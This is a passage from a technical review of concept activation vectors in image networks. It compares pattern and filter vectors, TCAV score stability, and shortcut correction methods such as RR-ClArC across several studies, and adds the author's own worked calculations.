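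- **Layer.** The researchers corrected the convolutional networks at one of their last three convolutional layers, and ViT at its last fully connected layer.
- **Training.** The networks also differ in their optimisers and early training data.

The optimiser alone can't explain the pattern of results, since VGG16 and ViT both used SGD but have the largest and smallest leads over the best filter. The choice of layer is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the preprint, Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG16 at each of its 13 convolutional layers in turn, and the pattern vector had a consistent advantage in the layers nearer the output. Its advantage within VGG16 could therefore change depending on the layer where the penalty is applied.

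The layer also determines which parts of the network the penalty can change. If only a linear layer follows, g is that layer's weights, so the penalty can directly change only those weights. In VGG16, several layers follow the last convolution, so the penalty acts on more of the network. This difference, rather than self-attention, could explain ViT's weak response to correction.

Repeating the training and correction on a version of VGG16 with normalisation layers could settle much of this. If its filter vectors worked much better against the timestamp than the original's, normalisation would be the likely cause. For ViT, the equivalent experiment would apply the penalty at several depths.

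### The same network in two versions of the paper

The preprint and the published paper both include EfficientNet-B0. The uncorrected network has the same accuracy in both versions, with and without each planted mark, but the corrected networks' accuracies differ between versions.

| Vector used for correction | Timestamp, preprint | Timestamp, published | Brightness, preprint | Brightness, published |
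|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Filter: lasso | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Filter: logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Filter: ridge regression | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Filter: SVM | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pattern | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

For the timestamp, every value in the column rises by about 0.1 from the preprint to the published paper, and the pattern vector's lead over the best filter barely changes. For brightness, the pattern vector's lead of 0.11 disappears. The preprint's results suggest that filter vectors are almost useless against brightness in this architecture, while the published results suggest that they are as good as pattern vectors.

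Since the uncorrected figures agree, the discrepancy probably comes from the correction. The preprint used the last convolutional layer, while the published version allows any of the last three. The two also list different learning rates for training the network, and in the preprint Pahde and colleagues corrected each network for ten passes through the data at a tenth of its training rate.

The strength of the penalty, λ, may matter too. In the preprint, the researchers used validation images to choose λ from a range up to 5 × 10⁹. For brightness in EfficientNet-B0, they chose that maximum for three of the four filter vectors and a tenth of it for the pattern vector, so the filters might have done better with a stronger penalty. This wouldn't explain the timestamp results, where the chosen values were far below the maximum.

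The preprint's ResNet18 results complicate the ranking. The pattern vector raised accuracy against the timestamp from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best filter. However, it reduced accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, which would lower overall accuracy if timestamps are rare. Against brightness, the pattern vector reached only 0.67, behind logistic regression at 0.74 and the SVM at 0.73.

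Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals in ResNet18 may be correlated with the direction of the brightness mark. This is plausible for X-rays, where denser bone looks brighter. If the network represents useful bone features partly along the same direction as added brightness, the penalty will suppress both, even with a perfect concept vector. A filter tilted away from those features might do less damage. Shortcut removal is therefore a useful test of a concept vector, but its success also depends on how the network represents everything else.

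### A ResNet18 trained on a thousand images

Delzer and Bender independently tested RR-ClArC, alongside P-ClArC and three methods that don't use concept vectors. Their networks were all ResNet18s trained from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining. The study therefore can't compare architectures, but it shows how much correction varies when the architecture stays fixed.

They used five datasets, each with two classes and one misleading feature:

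- **Squares:** the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness is misleading.
- **Smiling:** the task is to detect smiles, and the opacity of a watermark is misleading.
- **Blond:** the task is to detect blond hair, and gender is misleading.
- **Camelyon17:** the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue, and the colour cast of each hospital's images is misleading.
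- **Follicles:** the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and their size is misleading.

Every dataset except Follicles had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" version, 98% of one class has the misleading feature, compared with 2% of the other. In the "asymmetric" version, half of one class has it, compared with 2% of the other. The rarest combinations of class and feature each have eight training and two validation images.

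The table gives percent accuracy on test images when the researchers used correct labels for the feature. Each figure is an average that weights the four combinations of class and feature equally.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 |
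| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 |

RR-ClArC improved the network in eight of the nine cases, by 2 to 28 percentage points. It helped least with gender, which is probably the most complex of the misleading features and may not correspond to a single direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training images edited to change only the misleading feature, was the most consistent method overall. It had the highest accuracy in six of the nine cases and needs no concept vector.

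These results don't isolate the effect of pattern vectors. For each dataset, Delzer and Bender chose the vector type (pattern or SVM) along with other settings, including the layer, the class used to estimate the vector, and whether to pool the activations. They picked the combination with the best validation accuracy, so the table mixes both vector types.

Having so few examples also makes a pattern vector less accurate. In a symmetric dataset, each class has 8 training images of one kind and 392 of the other. If the noise in each of 512 dimensions is half as large as the signal, the vector's typical alignment is only about 0.24. In an asymmetric dataset, an analyst can use the evenly split class, with 200 images of each kind, and expect about 0.66. These estimates use the earlier formula for sampling error and are not from the study. If alignment were all that mattered, correction should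 work much better on the asymmetric datasets, but Delzer and Bender did not find this.

They also repeated the experiment with labels from an automatic method, which groups images by the parts that influenced the network's prediction. For symmetric Squares, only about three of the 1,000 labels were wrong, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Wrong labels can't have helped that much, so the change must come mostly from chance in tuning and training. The researchers point to the validation sets, where a whole group's accuracy depends on two images.

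That 7-point difference arose with the same architecture and almost the same labels, and it is larger than the pattern vector's lead over the best filter in the timestamp experiments with ResNet50, EfficientNet-B0 or ViT. Pahde and colleagues had far more images, so their results should be more stable. Repeating each correction with several random seeds would show whether leads of 1 to 5 points are real.

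## Redrawing the comparison images for networks trained on ImageNet

A concept vector depends on the comparison images, which analysts usually draw at random, so a new draw gives a new vector even if the network and the concept images stay the same. We need to know how much the vector changes before comparing architectures, because a difference between two networks could come from the draw. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) measured this change in eight large image networks, four convolutional and four transformer-based.

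### FastCAV and the pattern vector

FastCAV is a quick way to estimate a concept vector. The analyst computes the mean m of all the activations, from concept and comparison images together, subtracts it from the mean m_c of the concept images, and scales the result to length 1. If there are n_c concept images and n_r comparison images, and the comparison images have the mean m_r, then

$$m_c - m = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r}\,(m_c - m_r)$$

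The bracketed term on the right is the pattern vector, so FastCAV always points in the same direction, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors*. Results for FastCAV therefore apply to pattern vectors. FastCAV's main advantage is speed. It was on average 46 times as fast as training an SVM, which helps when a TCAV test needs hundreds of vectors.

### Thirty comparison sets per concept

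Schmalwasser and colleagues used 48 texture concepts, such as "striped" and "polka-dotted", from Broden, a collection of images labelled with visual concepts. They used the same 60 images per concept throughout. For comparison, they drew 60 random ImageNet photographs, and repeated this draw 30 times. For each draw, they estimated a pattern vector and an SVM vector from unpooled activations, and tested both on images they had not used for estimation.

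The table gives averages over several layers of each network. "Redraw similarity" is the average cosine between vectors from different comparison sets. "Agreement" is the average cosine between the pattern vector and the SVM's vector. The first four networks are convolutional.

| Network | Accuracy, pattern | Accuracy, SVM | Redraw similarity, pattern | Redraw similarity, SVM | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
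| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| RegNetY | 0.90 | – | 0.73 | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14 (CLIP) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.84 |

RegNetY has no SVM results here because the computation would have taken more than four days.

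The convolutional networks have somewhat higher accuracy and redraw similarity, but the ranges overlap, and agreement is about the same in both groups. ViT-B/16, the most standard of the transformers, has about the same redraw similarity as Inception-v3 and more than RegNetY. The other three transformers are much larger and were trained differently. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and the EVA networks learn from images with parts masked out. Their lower redraw similarity could come from this training, their size or the layers included in the average.

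The figures also depend on details of the experiment. In a smaller rerun by Schmalwasser and colleagues, the pattern vector's redraw similarity was 0.81 in EVA-02, up from 0.68, and 0.91 in ConvNeXt, up from 0.83. A gap of 0.1 between two networks is therefore weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

Among the further classifiers in the rerun, linear discriminant analysis did divide the networks clearly. It computes the filter Σ⁻¹p, where Σ is an estimate of the within-group covariance. Its redraw similarity was between 0.03 and 0.13 in Inception-v3, ResNet50 and RegNetY, but between 0.42 and 0.56 in ConvNeXt and all four transformers. Its accuracy was also lower in the first three networks (0.63 to 0.76) than in the other five (0.79 to 0.90).

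ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with details borrowed from transformers, including normalisation across the channels at each position and a smooth activation function. The three older designs normalise each channel across many images and set negative values to zero. So normalisation or the activation function may affect filter vectors more than convolution does. This explanation is tentative because 120 images are too few to properly estimate a covariance matrix in 100,000 dimensions, and the result may depend on how the software compensates for having too few images.

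### What a redraw similarity of 0.8 means

Two redrawn pattern vectors share their concept images, and therefore also share any sampling error in the concept mean. Let p be the pattern vector that unlimited data would give, and let e be the typical squared length of the sampling error in each group's mean. If both groups vary equally, the redraw similarity s is roughly

$$s = \frac{|p|^2 + e}{|p|^2 + 2e}$$

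If the layer contains no trace of the concept, p is zero and s is 0.5, so a redraw similarity of 0.6 is only slightly above this baseline. The formula also gives the typical cosine between one estimated vector and p as √(2s − 1), which is 0.80 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for ViT-H/14. (These calculations are not in the paper.) Images of one texture probably vary less than random photographs, which would make these cosines too low. If the concept group had half the variance of the random group, the cosine for ViT-H/14 would be 0.64.

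Even p may not be the signal direction. The concept images come from Broden and the comparison images from ImageNet, so any consistent difference between the two collections is part of p. If the texture images are mostly close-ups, the vector from every redraw will point partly towards "close-up". A vector with this error can still be very stable, and the difference between the collections would raise its accuracy.

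### High agreement and the divergence for planted marks

Pahde and colleagues found a large gap between filter and pattern vectors for planted marks, whereas Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude from an agreement of 0.8 to 0.9 that the two estimators find similar directions. The numbers conflict less than these descriptions suggest, since a cosine of 0.84 is still an angle of about 33 degrees. In the two-dimensional example with the distractor at 45°, the cosine between filter and pattern was 0.83, and that difference was enough to lead to a wrong conclusion about the network.

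Averaging over layers also hides lower values. These are the results for the layer just before each network's output:

| Network | Accuracy, pattern | Accuracy, SVM | Redraw similarity, pattern | Redraw similarity, SVM | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| ResNet50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
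| RegNetY | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| ViT-H/14 (CLIP) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

RegNetY has the lowest agreement and is missing from the averages in the first table. Its vectors at this layer have 1,064,448 entries, more than ten times ResNet50's 100,352, but the two networks have almost the same redraw similarity for pattern vectors. The number of dimensions alone evidently does not determine how stable a pattern vector is.

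It does help to explain the agreement. An SVM needs enough examples to learn how the activations vary before it can turn its vector away from a distractor, and 120 images give little information about variation in 100,000 dimensions. With so few images in so many dimensions, most of them become support vectors, the examples that determine the boundary. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with 50 images per group and found that 52 to 88% of the concept images and 79 to nearly 100% of the comparison images were support vectors. An SVM's vector is a weighted sum of its support vectors, with positive weights for concept images and negative weights for the others. If almost every image has a similar weight, this sum is close to the difference between the two means.

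High agreement can therefore arise without any concept. If activations varied equally in all of these dimensions, an SVM trained on random labels would agree almost perfectly with the difference between the means, because both would reflect the same chance differences between the samples. The vectors of Pahde and colleagues appear to have at most about 2,000 entries, and their skin dataset has 25,331 images, so their classifiers were much more likely to learn the distractors. Regularisation may have contributed too, since a strong penalty turns a filter into a pattern, as Schnoor and colleagues derive for ridge regression with groups of equal size.

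The SVM vectors seem to tilt somewhat even here. If their deviations from the pattern vectors were unrelated from one draw to the next, their redraw similarity in ResNet50's last layer would be about 0.78² × 0.82, or 0.49. The measured value is only 0.19, which suggests that the SVM discards part of what the pattern vectors from different draws have in common, as a filter does when it tilts away from directions in which all the images vary. Accuracy doesn't reveal this, since both kinds of vector are 98% accurate in that layer.

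Sample size also explains why the pattern vector was more accurate than the SVM in 43.6% of cases across all the layers and networks here, and less accurate in only 36.9%. The earlier theory, in which the best filter separates the groups at least as well as the pattern vector, assumes unlimited data. Each method was sometimes far more accurate than the other. At one layer of ViT-B/16, an SVM reached 95% accuracy and the pattern vector only 55%. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the activations there varied much more in some directions than in others.

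### How fast the variance falls

More comparison images make a vector more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this happens. They define the variance of a concept vector as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws. Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. The concept images stay fixed while the number N of comparison images grows. If w_N is the resulting vector and w_∞ the vector it settles on, then for large N

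$$\sqrt{N}\,(w_N - w_\infty) \approx \mathcal{N}(0, V)$$

where V is a fixed covariance matrix. The variance is therefore about tr(V)/N, and ten times as many comparison images should cut it to a tenth. The theorem assumes that w_N does settle on a fixed vector, so it gives the rate of convergence but does not prove convergence. For pattern vectors the rule is exact and needs no such assumption, because the variance of a mean is always proportional to 1/N.

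Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rule with 10 to 300 comparison images and fitted curves of the form a/N + b. The theory predicts that b is zero. The table shows their fits for texture concepts at one layer of a ResNet-50 and the variances calculated from them.

| Estimator | Fitted variance | N = 30 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
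| SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The pattern vector behaves almost as predicted. The SVM hardly improves, although Wenkmann and Garreau describe all their estimators as approximately following the rule. One possible reason is that the SVM's training algorithm processes examples in random order, which adds variation that more images may not remove.

These numbers are also consistent with the redraw experiment. The size of the variances suggests that the vectors had length 1. If so, the average cosine between two draws is one minus the variance, and at N = 60 the fits would give average cosines of 0.87 for the pattern vector and 0.46 for the SVM. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured 0.82 and 0.40 in their ResNet50, averaged over its layers.

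Wenkmann and Garreau found similar scaling in several convolutional networks and in ViT-B/16. The constants depend on the layer at least as much as on the network. With logistic regression and N = 100, the fits give variances of 0.18 and 0.12 at two layers of the ResNet-50, and 0.15 and 0.12 at two layers of CLIP's image network. A comparison of one layer from each network could therefore show either one to be more stable, depending on the layers chosen.

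All of these variances describe the spread around the best vector for one particular set of concept images. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept images as random too, and derive the full covariance of the pattern vector:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c} + \frac{\Sigma_r}{n_r}$$

Here Σ_c and Σ_r are the covariances within the concept group and the comparison group. If each group starts with 60 images and the covariances are equal, adding comparison images can't reduce the variance by more than half. Reducing it further requires more concept images, which are usually scarcer.

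### TCAV scores that stay unstable

A more stable vector does not always give a more stable TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of that sensitivity, which affects the score because TCAV counts only signs. The sign keeps flipping as N grows only if the true sensitivity is exactly zero. Otherwise it settles, but an image with half the sensitivity needs four times as many comparison images.

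They advise splitting the available comparison images into several sets, computing a score from each, and averaging the scores. This reduces the variance for borderline images, but each vector is noisier because it comes from fewer images. If the sensitivity estimated from all the images is on average two standard errors above zero, it will be positive 98% of the time. Splitting the images into four sets doubles the standard error and lowers that figure to 84%. The average score therefore moves towards 0.5, and the concept appears less influential than it is.

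A test by Schmalwasser and colleagues on Inception-v3 may show the same effect. They used ACE, which finds concepts automatically by grouping similar image patches, and listed the four most important concepts for each of three classes. All 12 TCAV scores were 0.01 to 0.10 higher with pattern vectors than with the noisier SVM vectors.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, recommend using all the images for one vector and changing the score instead. They replace the all-or-nothing vote of each image with a gradual one. Let S be an image's sensitivity and τ its standard error, which the analyst calculates from the estimated covariance of the concept vector. The image's vote is then

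$$\Phi(\kappa S/\tau)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. The score for a class is the average vote of its images. With κ = 1, and with no prior preference for any value of the true sensitivity, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If S is 0.2 and τ is 0.4, the image contributes 0.69. If another draw gives an S of −0.1, it contributes 0.40, whereas its vote in ordinary TCAV would fall from 1 to 0.

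This reduces but does not eliminate the instability. For an image with no true sensitivity, the vote with κ = 1 is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the ordinary vote. Neither variance falls as the sample grows, because S and τ shrink together. A smaller κ gives more stable votes that stay closer to 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues show that κ = 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as averaging over s separate sets, with no higher variance. For a neutral image and five sets, the variance falls from 0.050 to 0.032. These results assume normally distributed sensitivities and a known covariance, which an analyst has to estimate in practice.

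The test of the method used photographs of birds, a ResNet-18, ten attributes and 250 redraws per setting. The smooth score with the smaller κ closely matched the average over five sets and varied less. Concepts kept almost the same ranking, so the smooth score mainly changes how confident an analyst should be.

The bird test showed that smoothing cannot separate an attribute from the species that most often have it. The researchers compared the scores with two reference vectors. The first was the difference between all the birds with an attribute and all those without it. The second was the average of such differences within each species, which keeps the vector from pointing partly towards the species that most often have the attribute. For some versions of the smooth score, the error relative to the second reference rose slightly as the sample grew, because the estimates were converging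 on the first reference, which mixes the attribute with species.

### Random and chosen comparison images

Drawing new images from the same collection changes a pattern vector only randomly, and the change shrinks as the sets grow. Switching to a different kind of comparison image shifts the vector by the difference between the two comparison means, and using more images doesn't shrink this shift.

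An invented example shows that this can help or harm. Suppose activations have three coordinates, which represent lines, the parallel arrangement of lines, and being a close-up. Adding stripes to a photograph moves its activation along (1, 1, 0), but the concept images are close-ups of stripes, and their mean activation is (1, 1, 1).

| Comparison images | Their mean | Pattern vector | Alignment |
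|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 |
| Close-ups of zigzags | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Close-ups of plain surfaces | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |

Plain surfaces resemble the concept images in everything except the stripes, so subtracting their mean removes the distractor. Zigzags also share the lines, which are part of the concept, so subtracting their mean removes the lines too. The resulting vector distinguishes stripes from zigzags well but is less useful for predicting what happens when stripes appear in a photograph. Comparison images should therefore match the concept images in irrelevant respects but lack the concept's features.

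Classification accuracy is a poor basis for choosing comparison images, because changing the images also changes how hard the classification is. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimated vectors for chest X-ray findings in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. They expected accuracy to rise when they replaced random comparison X-rays with X-rays whose reports ruled out the finding, but it fell for pattern vectors, SVMs and sparse logistic regression. In the skin cancer network of Nicolson and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy rose when doctors' labels confirmed that the comparison images lacked the feature.

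Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect a sampling problem in their negative examples. Another possibility is that radiologists mostly rule out a finding when something in the image or the patient's history suggests it. X-rays with the finding ruled out would then look more like the positive ones than random X-rays do. The concept vector could therefore be more specific despite the lower accuracy, but nobody has measured its alignment.

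### Retraining the same architecture

Redrawing comparison images cannot show how much a result depends on which trained copy of the network is used. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a small convolutional network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from ten-second electrocardiogram segments. They used the same data for each copy and changed only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

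They tested three concepts (irregular heartbeat timing, the share of abnormal beats, and closeness in time to a change of rhythm) at three depths. For each combination, they trained logistic regression vectors on 200 random subsamples, with up to 300 stretches in each group, and compared the TCAV scores with those from random labels. They estimated the vectors only from stretches without atrial fibrillation, so that no vector could simply represent the diagnosis. In the first copy, this restriction alone changed three of the nine results. One association reversed, one lost significance and one gained it.

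The table counts the copies in which each concept had a significant positive or negative association with the diagnosis.

| Concept | Depth | Positive | Negative | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular timing | middle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Irregular timing | final | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Abnormal beats | early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Abnormal beats | middle | 3 | 2 | 0 |
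| Abnormal beats | final | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Rhythm change | early | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Rhythm change | middle | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Rhythm change | final | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In four of the nine rows, copies of the same architecture gave significant results in opposite directions. An analyst with only one copy would have seen no sign of this disagreement, because each result was significant over 200 subsamples.

Jennah and colleagues say that three associations replicated, but only two meet their rule, which requires significance in all five copies, including the first. The middle row for rhythm change fails that test. They also say that only one reversal would remain if they required three copies to disagree with the first, but their table contains two. Neither error affects whether the reversals exist.

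The strength of the reversals is less certain. The 200 subsamples overlap, so treating them as independent makes small effects look more significant than they are. The table of individual copies gives the signs of the effects but not their sizes. At the final depth, a single vector may be able to score only 0 or 1, as noted earlier for last layers, which would exaggerate small changes. The data come from only 84 recordings, and five copies are too few to estimate how often reversals occur in general.

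We also can't tell whether the copies use the concepts differently or whether their filter vectors tilt differently. Repeating the test with pattern vectors would help separate these explanations. Either way, comparing architectures requires several trained copies of each. The eight-network comparison has only one trained network per architecture, so even with 30 redraws, a difference between two networks could come from their particular training runs.

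## Faces, birds and concepts that occur together

Pattern vectors pick up any second concept that is more common in one of the two groups, as in the earlier example of zebras on grass. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, neckties and beards both appear almost only on men. Beards are therefore more common in photographs with a necktie than in those without one, and this difference becomes part of the "necktie" vector.

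### How a second concept enters the average

Suppose that two concepts add up in an activation x:

$$x = t\,s + u\,d + n$$

Here t is 1 if the first concept is present and 0 otherwise, u does the same for the second concept, s and d are their signal directions, and n is noise. Let q₁ be the share of examples with the first concept that also contain the second, and q₀ the share of the comparison set that contains the second. The difference between the group means is then

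$$p = s + (q_1 - q_0)\,d$$

The pattern vector is the signal plus the second concept's direction, weighted by the difference in that concept's frequency. Adding more examples does not reduce this error, because it does not come from sampling.

For example, suppose s is (1, 0), d is (0, 1), the second concept appears in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, and the noise has a variance of 0.04 in each coordinate. (This example and the table below are new calculations, not results from the studies.) The pattern vector is then (1, 0.6), with an alignment of 0.86.

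The ideal filter does better. The second concept is present in only some examples of each group, so the second coordinate has a variance of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Dividing each entry of p by its variance gives (25, 3), or (1, 0.12) after rescaling, with an alignment of 0.99. This reverses the ranking from most of the earlier experiments, where the pattern vector had the higher alignment.

| Second concept among positives / negatives | Alignment, pattern vector | Alignment, ideal filter vector |
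|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the last row the two concepts always occur together, so neither estimator can separate them. The filter works well until the correlation is strong. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports a similar pattern for trained linear classifiers, which identified concepts consistently up to a correlation of 0.5 between pairs of concepts and got worse above that. The 80/20 row has a correlation of 0.6.

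The filter's advantage depends on low noise and on the angle between the concepts. If the noise variance is 1 instead of 0.04, the filter's alignment in the 80/20 case falls to 0.89. If s and d have a cosine of 0.8, the pattern vector has an alignment of 0.97 and the filter only 0.88, because turning the filter away from the second concept also turns it away from much of the signal.

Even an alignment of 0.99 can lead to a wrong TCAV score. Suppose the network uses only the second concept, so the gradient is (0, 1) and the correct sensitivity to the first concept is zero. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is 0.51 for the pattern vector and 0.12 for the filter. Both are positive for every image, so both TCAV scores are 1. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes auditing many concepts together, also describes how a concept the network never used can appear important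 if it is correlated with one the network did use.

### Training concept vectors to be perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to separate correlated concepts by estimating all their vectors together and penalising any that are not perpendicular. For concept vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, each of length 1, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pattern}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} (c_i \cdot c_j)^2$$

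The first term is the regression error that defines ordinary pattern vectors. The second is the sum of the squared cosines between the vectors of different concepts, and λ sets its weight. A variant of the loss gives extra weight to chosen pairs, such as two concepts known to be correlated.

They tested the method on the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and ResNet18, using two datasets. For CelebA, the networks had to recognise blond hair, and the concepts were the dataset's 40 attributes. The other dataset was a 50-class version of FunnyBirds in which they correlated beaks with tails. For example, 70% of the birds with the first beak have the first tail, compared with 15% of the birds with any other beak.

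We can use the formula for p to estimate how much the planted correlation harms a pattern vector, though the paper doesn't include this estimate. The vector for the first beak contains 0.55 of the first tail's direction and negative amounts of the other two tails' directions. If all the parts have perpendicular directions of equal length and the four beaks are equally common, the cosine between this vector and the one we would get without the correlation is 0.86. The planted correlation is therefore about as harmful as the one in the 80/20 example.

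In both networks and on both datasets, 300 rounds of training made ordinary pattern vectors perpendicular or nearly so. In most cases, average separability rose slightly at first, then settled a little below its starting value, but the change varied by concept. In VGG16 on CelebA, separability improved most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair".

In VGG16 on CelebA, penalty weights (λ) between 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular vectors with slightly better separability than no penalty. With much larger weights, separability dropped sharply because the penalty outweighed the data.

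These results give no sign that the two architectures differ, but they don't rule out a difference. Both networks have 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, so 40 vectors can easily be made perpendicular whatever the network has learned. The closer analysis also uses a different network for each dataset. The separate results for each concept and the heatmaps come from VGG16 on CelebA, while the detailed similarity matrices come from ResNet18 on FunnyBirds.

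Comparing alignment would be more informative, but Erogullari and colleagues did not measure it and used separability as a stand-in. They could have tested alignment directly with FunnyBirds, because the framework can swap a bird's beak and leave everything else unchanged.

### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Two further experiments tested the vectors by using them. In the first, the researchers added the "necktie" vector to the internal code of a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses a face into a list of numbers and generates an image from that list. The ordinary pattern vector added neckties but also moustaches and glasses, while the perpendicular vector added neckties with fewer of these side effects. Unlike separability, this is direct evidence of what moving along the vector does, but it comes from looking at example pictures rather than counting the side effects.

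The second experiment removed a shortcut from VGG16. The researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond faces in CelebA and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the timestamped images and 10% of the rest, so that the two were correlated. They then applied P-ClArC, which removes the activation's component along the timestamp vector.

With the ordinary pattern vector, accuracy improved slightly on images with a timestamp but dropped considerably on clean ones. The perpendicular vector gave good accuracy on both. Heatmaps for the ordinary vector highlighted both the box and the timestamp, while heatmaps for the perpendicular vector highlighted mainly the timestamp.

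Suppressing the "blond" direction may have caused more of the damage on clean images than the box did. By the formula above, the timestamp's pattern vector contains 0.4 of the box's direction. If 15% of the faces are blond, then 93% of the faces with a timestamp are blond, compared with 10% of the others, so the vector also contains 0.84 of the "blond" direction (this estimate is not in the paper). Removing the vector would therefore suppress the feature that the network has to recognise.

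Estimating the vector from images of a single class, as Delzer and Bender advise, would prevent this. Erogullari and colleagues don't mention restricting their pattern vectors to one class. Their experiment therefore shows that perpendicular vectors perform better than a flawed baseline, but not that they perform better than vectors estimated from a well-chosen comparison set. A vector estimated from one class would still include the box, so it would need some correction for that.

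### When concepts should not be perpendicular

Making two vectors perpendicular gives the right answer if the network's own signal directions are perpendicular. If they are not, the correction can go too far. The next table uses the 80/20 correlation again, assumes that each concept appears in half of the examples, and supposes that training moves the two pattern vectors apart by equal amounts until they meet at a right angle. (These are also new calculations.)

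| True cosine between the concepts | Alignment, pattern vector | Alignment after making the vectors perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

An analyst who measured only separability would miss the problem in the last row. If two concepts occur independently of each other but their directions have a cosine of 0.6, the pattern vector is exactly right, and making the vectors perpendicular lowers its alignment from 1 to 0.95. With a noise variance of 0.04, the AUC nevertheless rises from 0.980 to 0.997, because the tilted vector responds less to the second concept. The small gains in separability that Erogullari and colleagues found could therefore mean either that the vectors came closer to the signal directions or that they became better filters.

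Some of CelebA's labels are related by meaning, not just by coincidence. Someone with a goatee can't also have "no beard", and lipstick is a kind of make-up. If adding lipstick to a face really makes it look more made up, it makes sense for the network to give "lipstick" and "heavy makeup" similar directions, and perpendicular vectors would misrepresent the network. Concepts in language models can be related by meaning too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that toxicity and sentiment may be inseparable to some extent, since toxic text is usually negative. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.94 between the vectors for warmth and empathy in one layer of Qwen3-8B, compared with a median of 0.16 between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts.

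Mutually exclusive options cause another problem. Every bird in FunnyBirds has exactly one of four beaks, so a weighted sum of the four pattern vectors is zero, and the vectors span only three dimensions. Four perpendicular vectors need four dimensions, so the training must add a direction along which the average activations for the four beaks do not differ. The data contain no evidence about what that direction should be.

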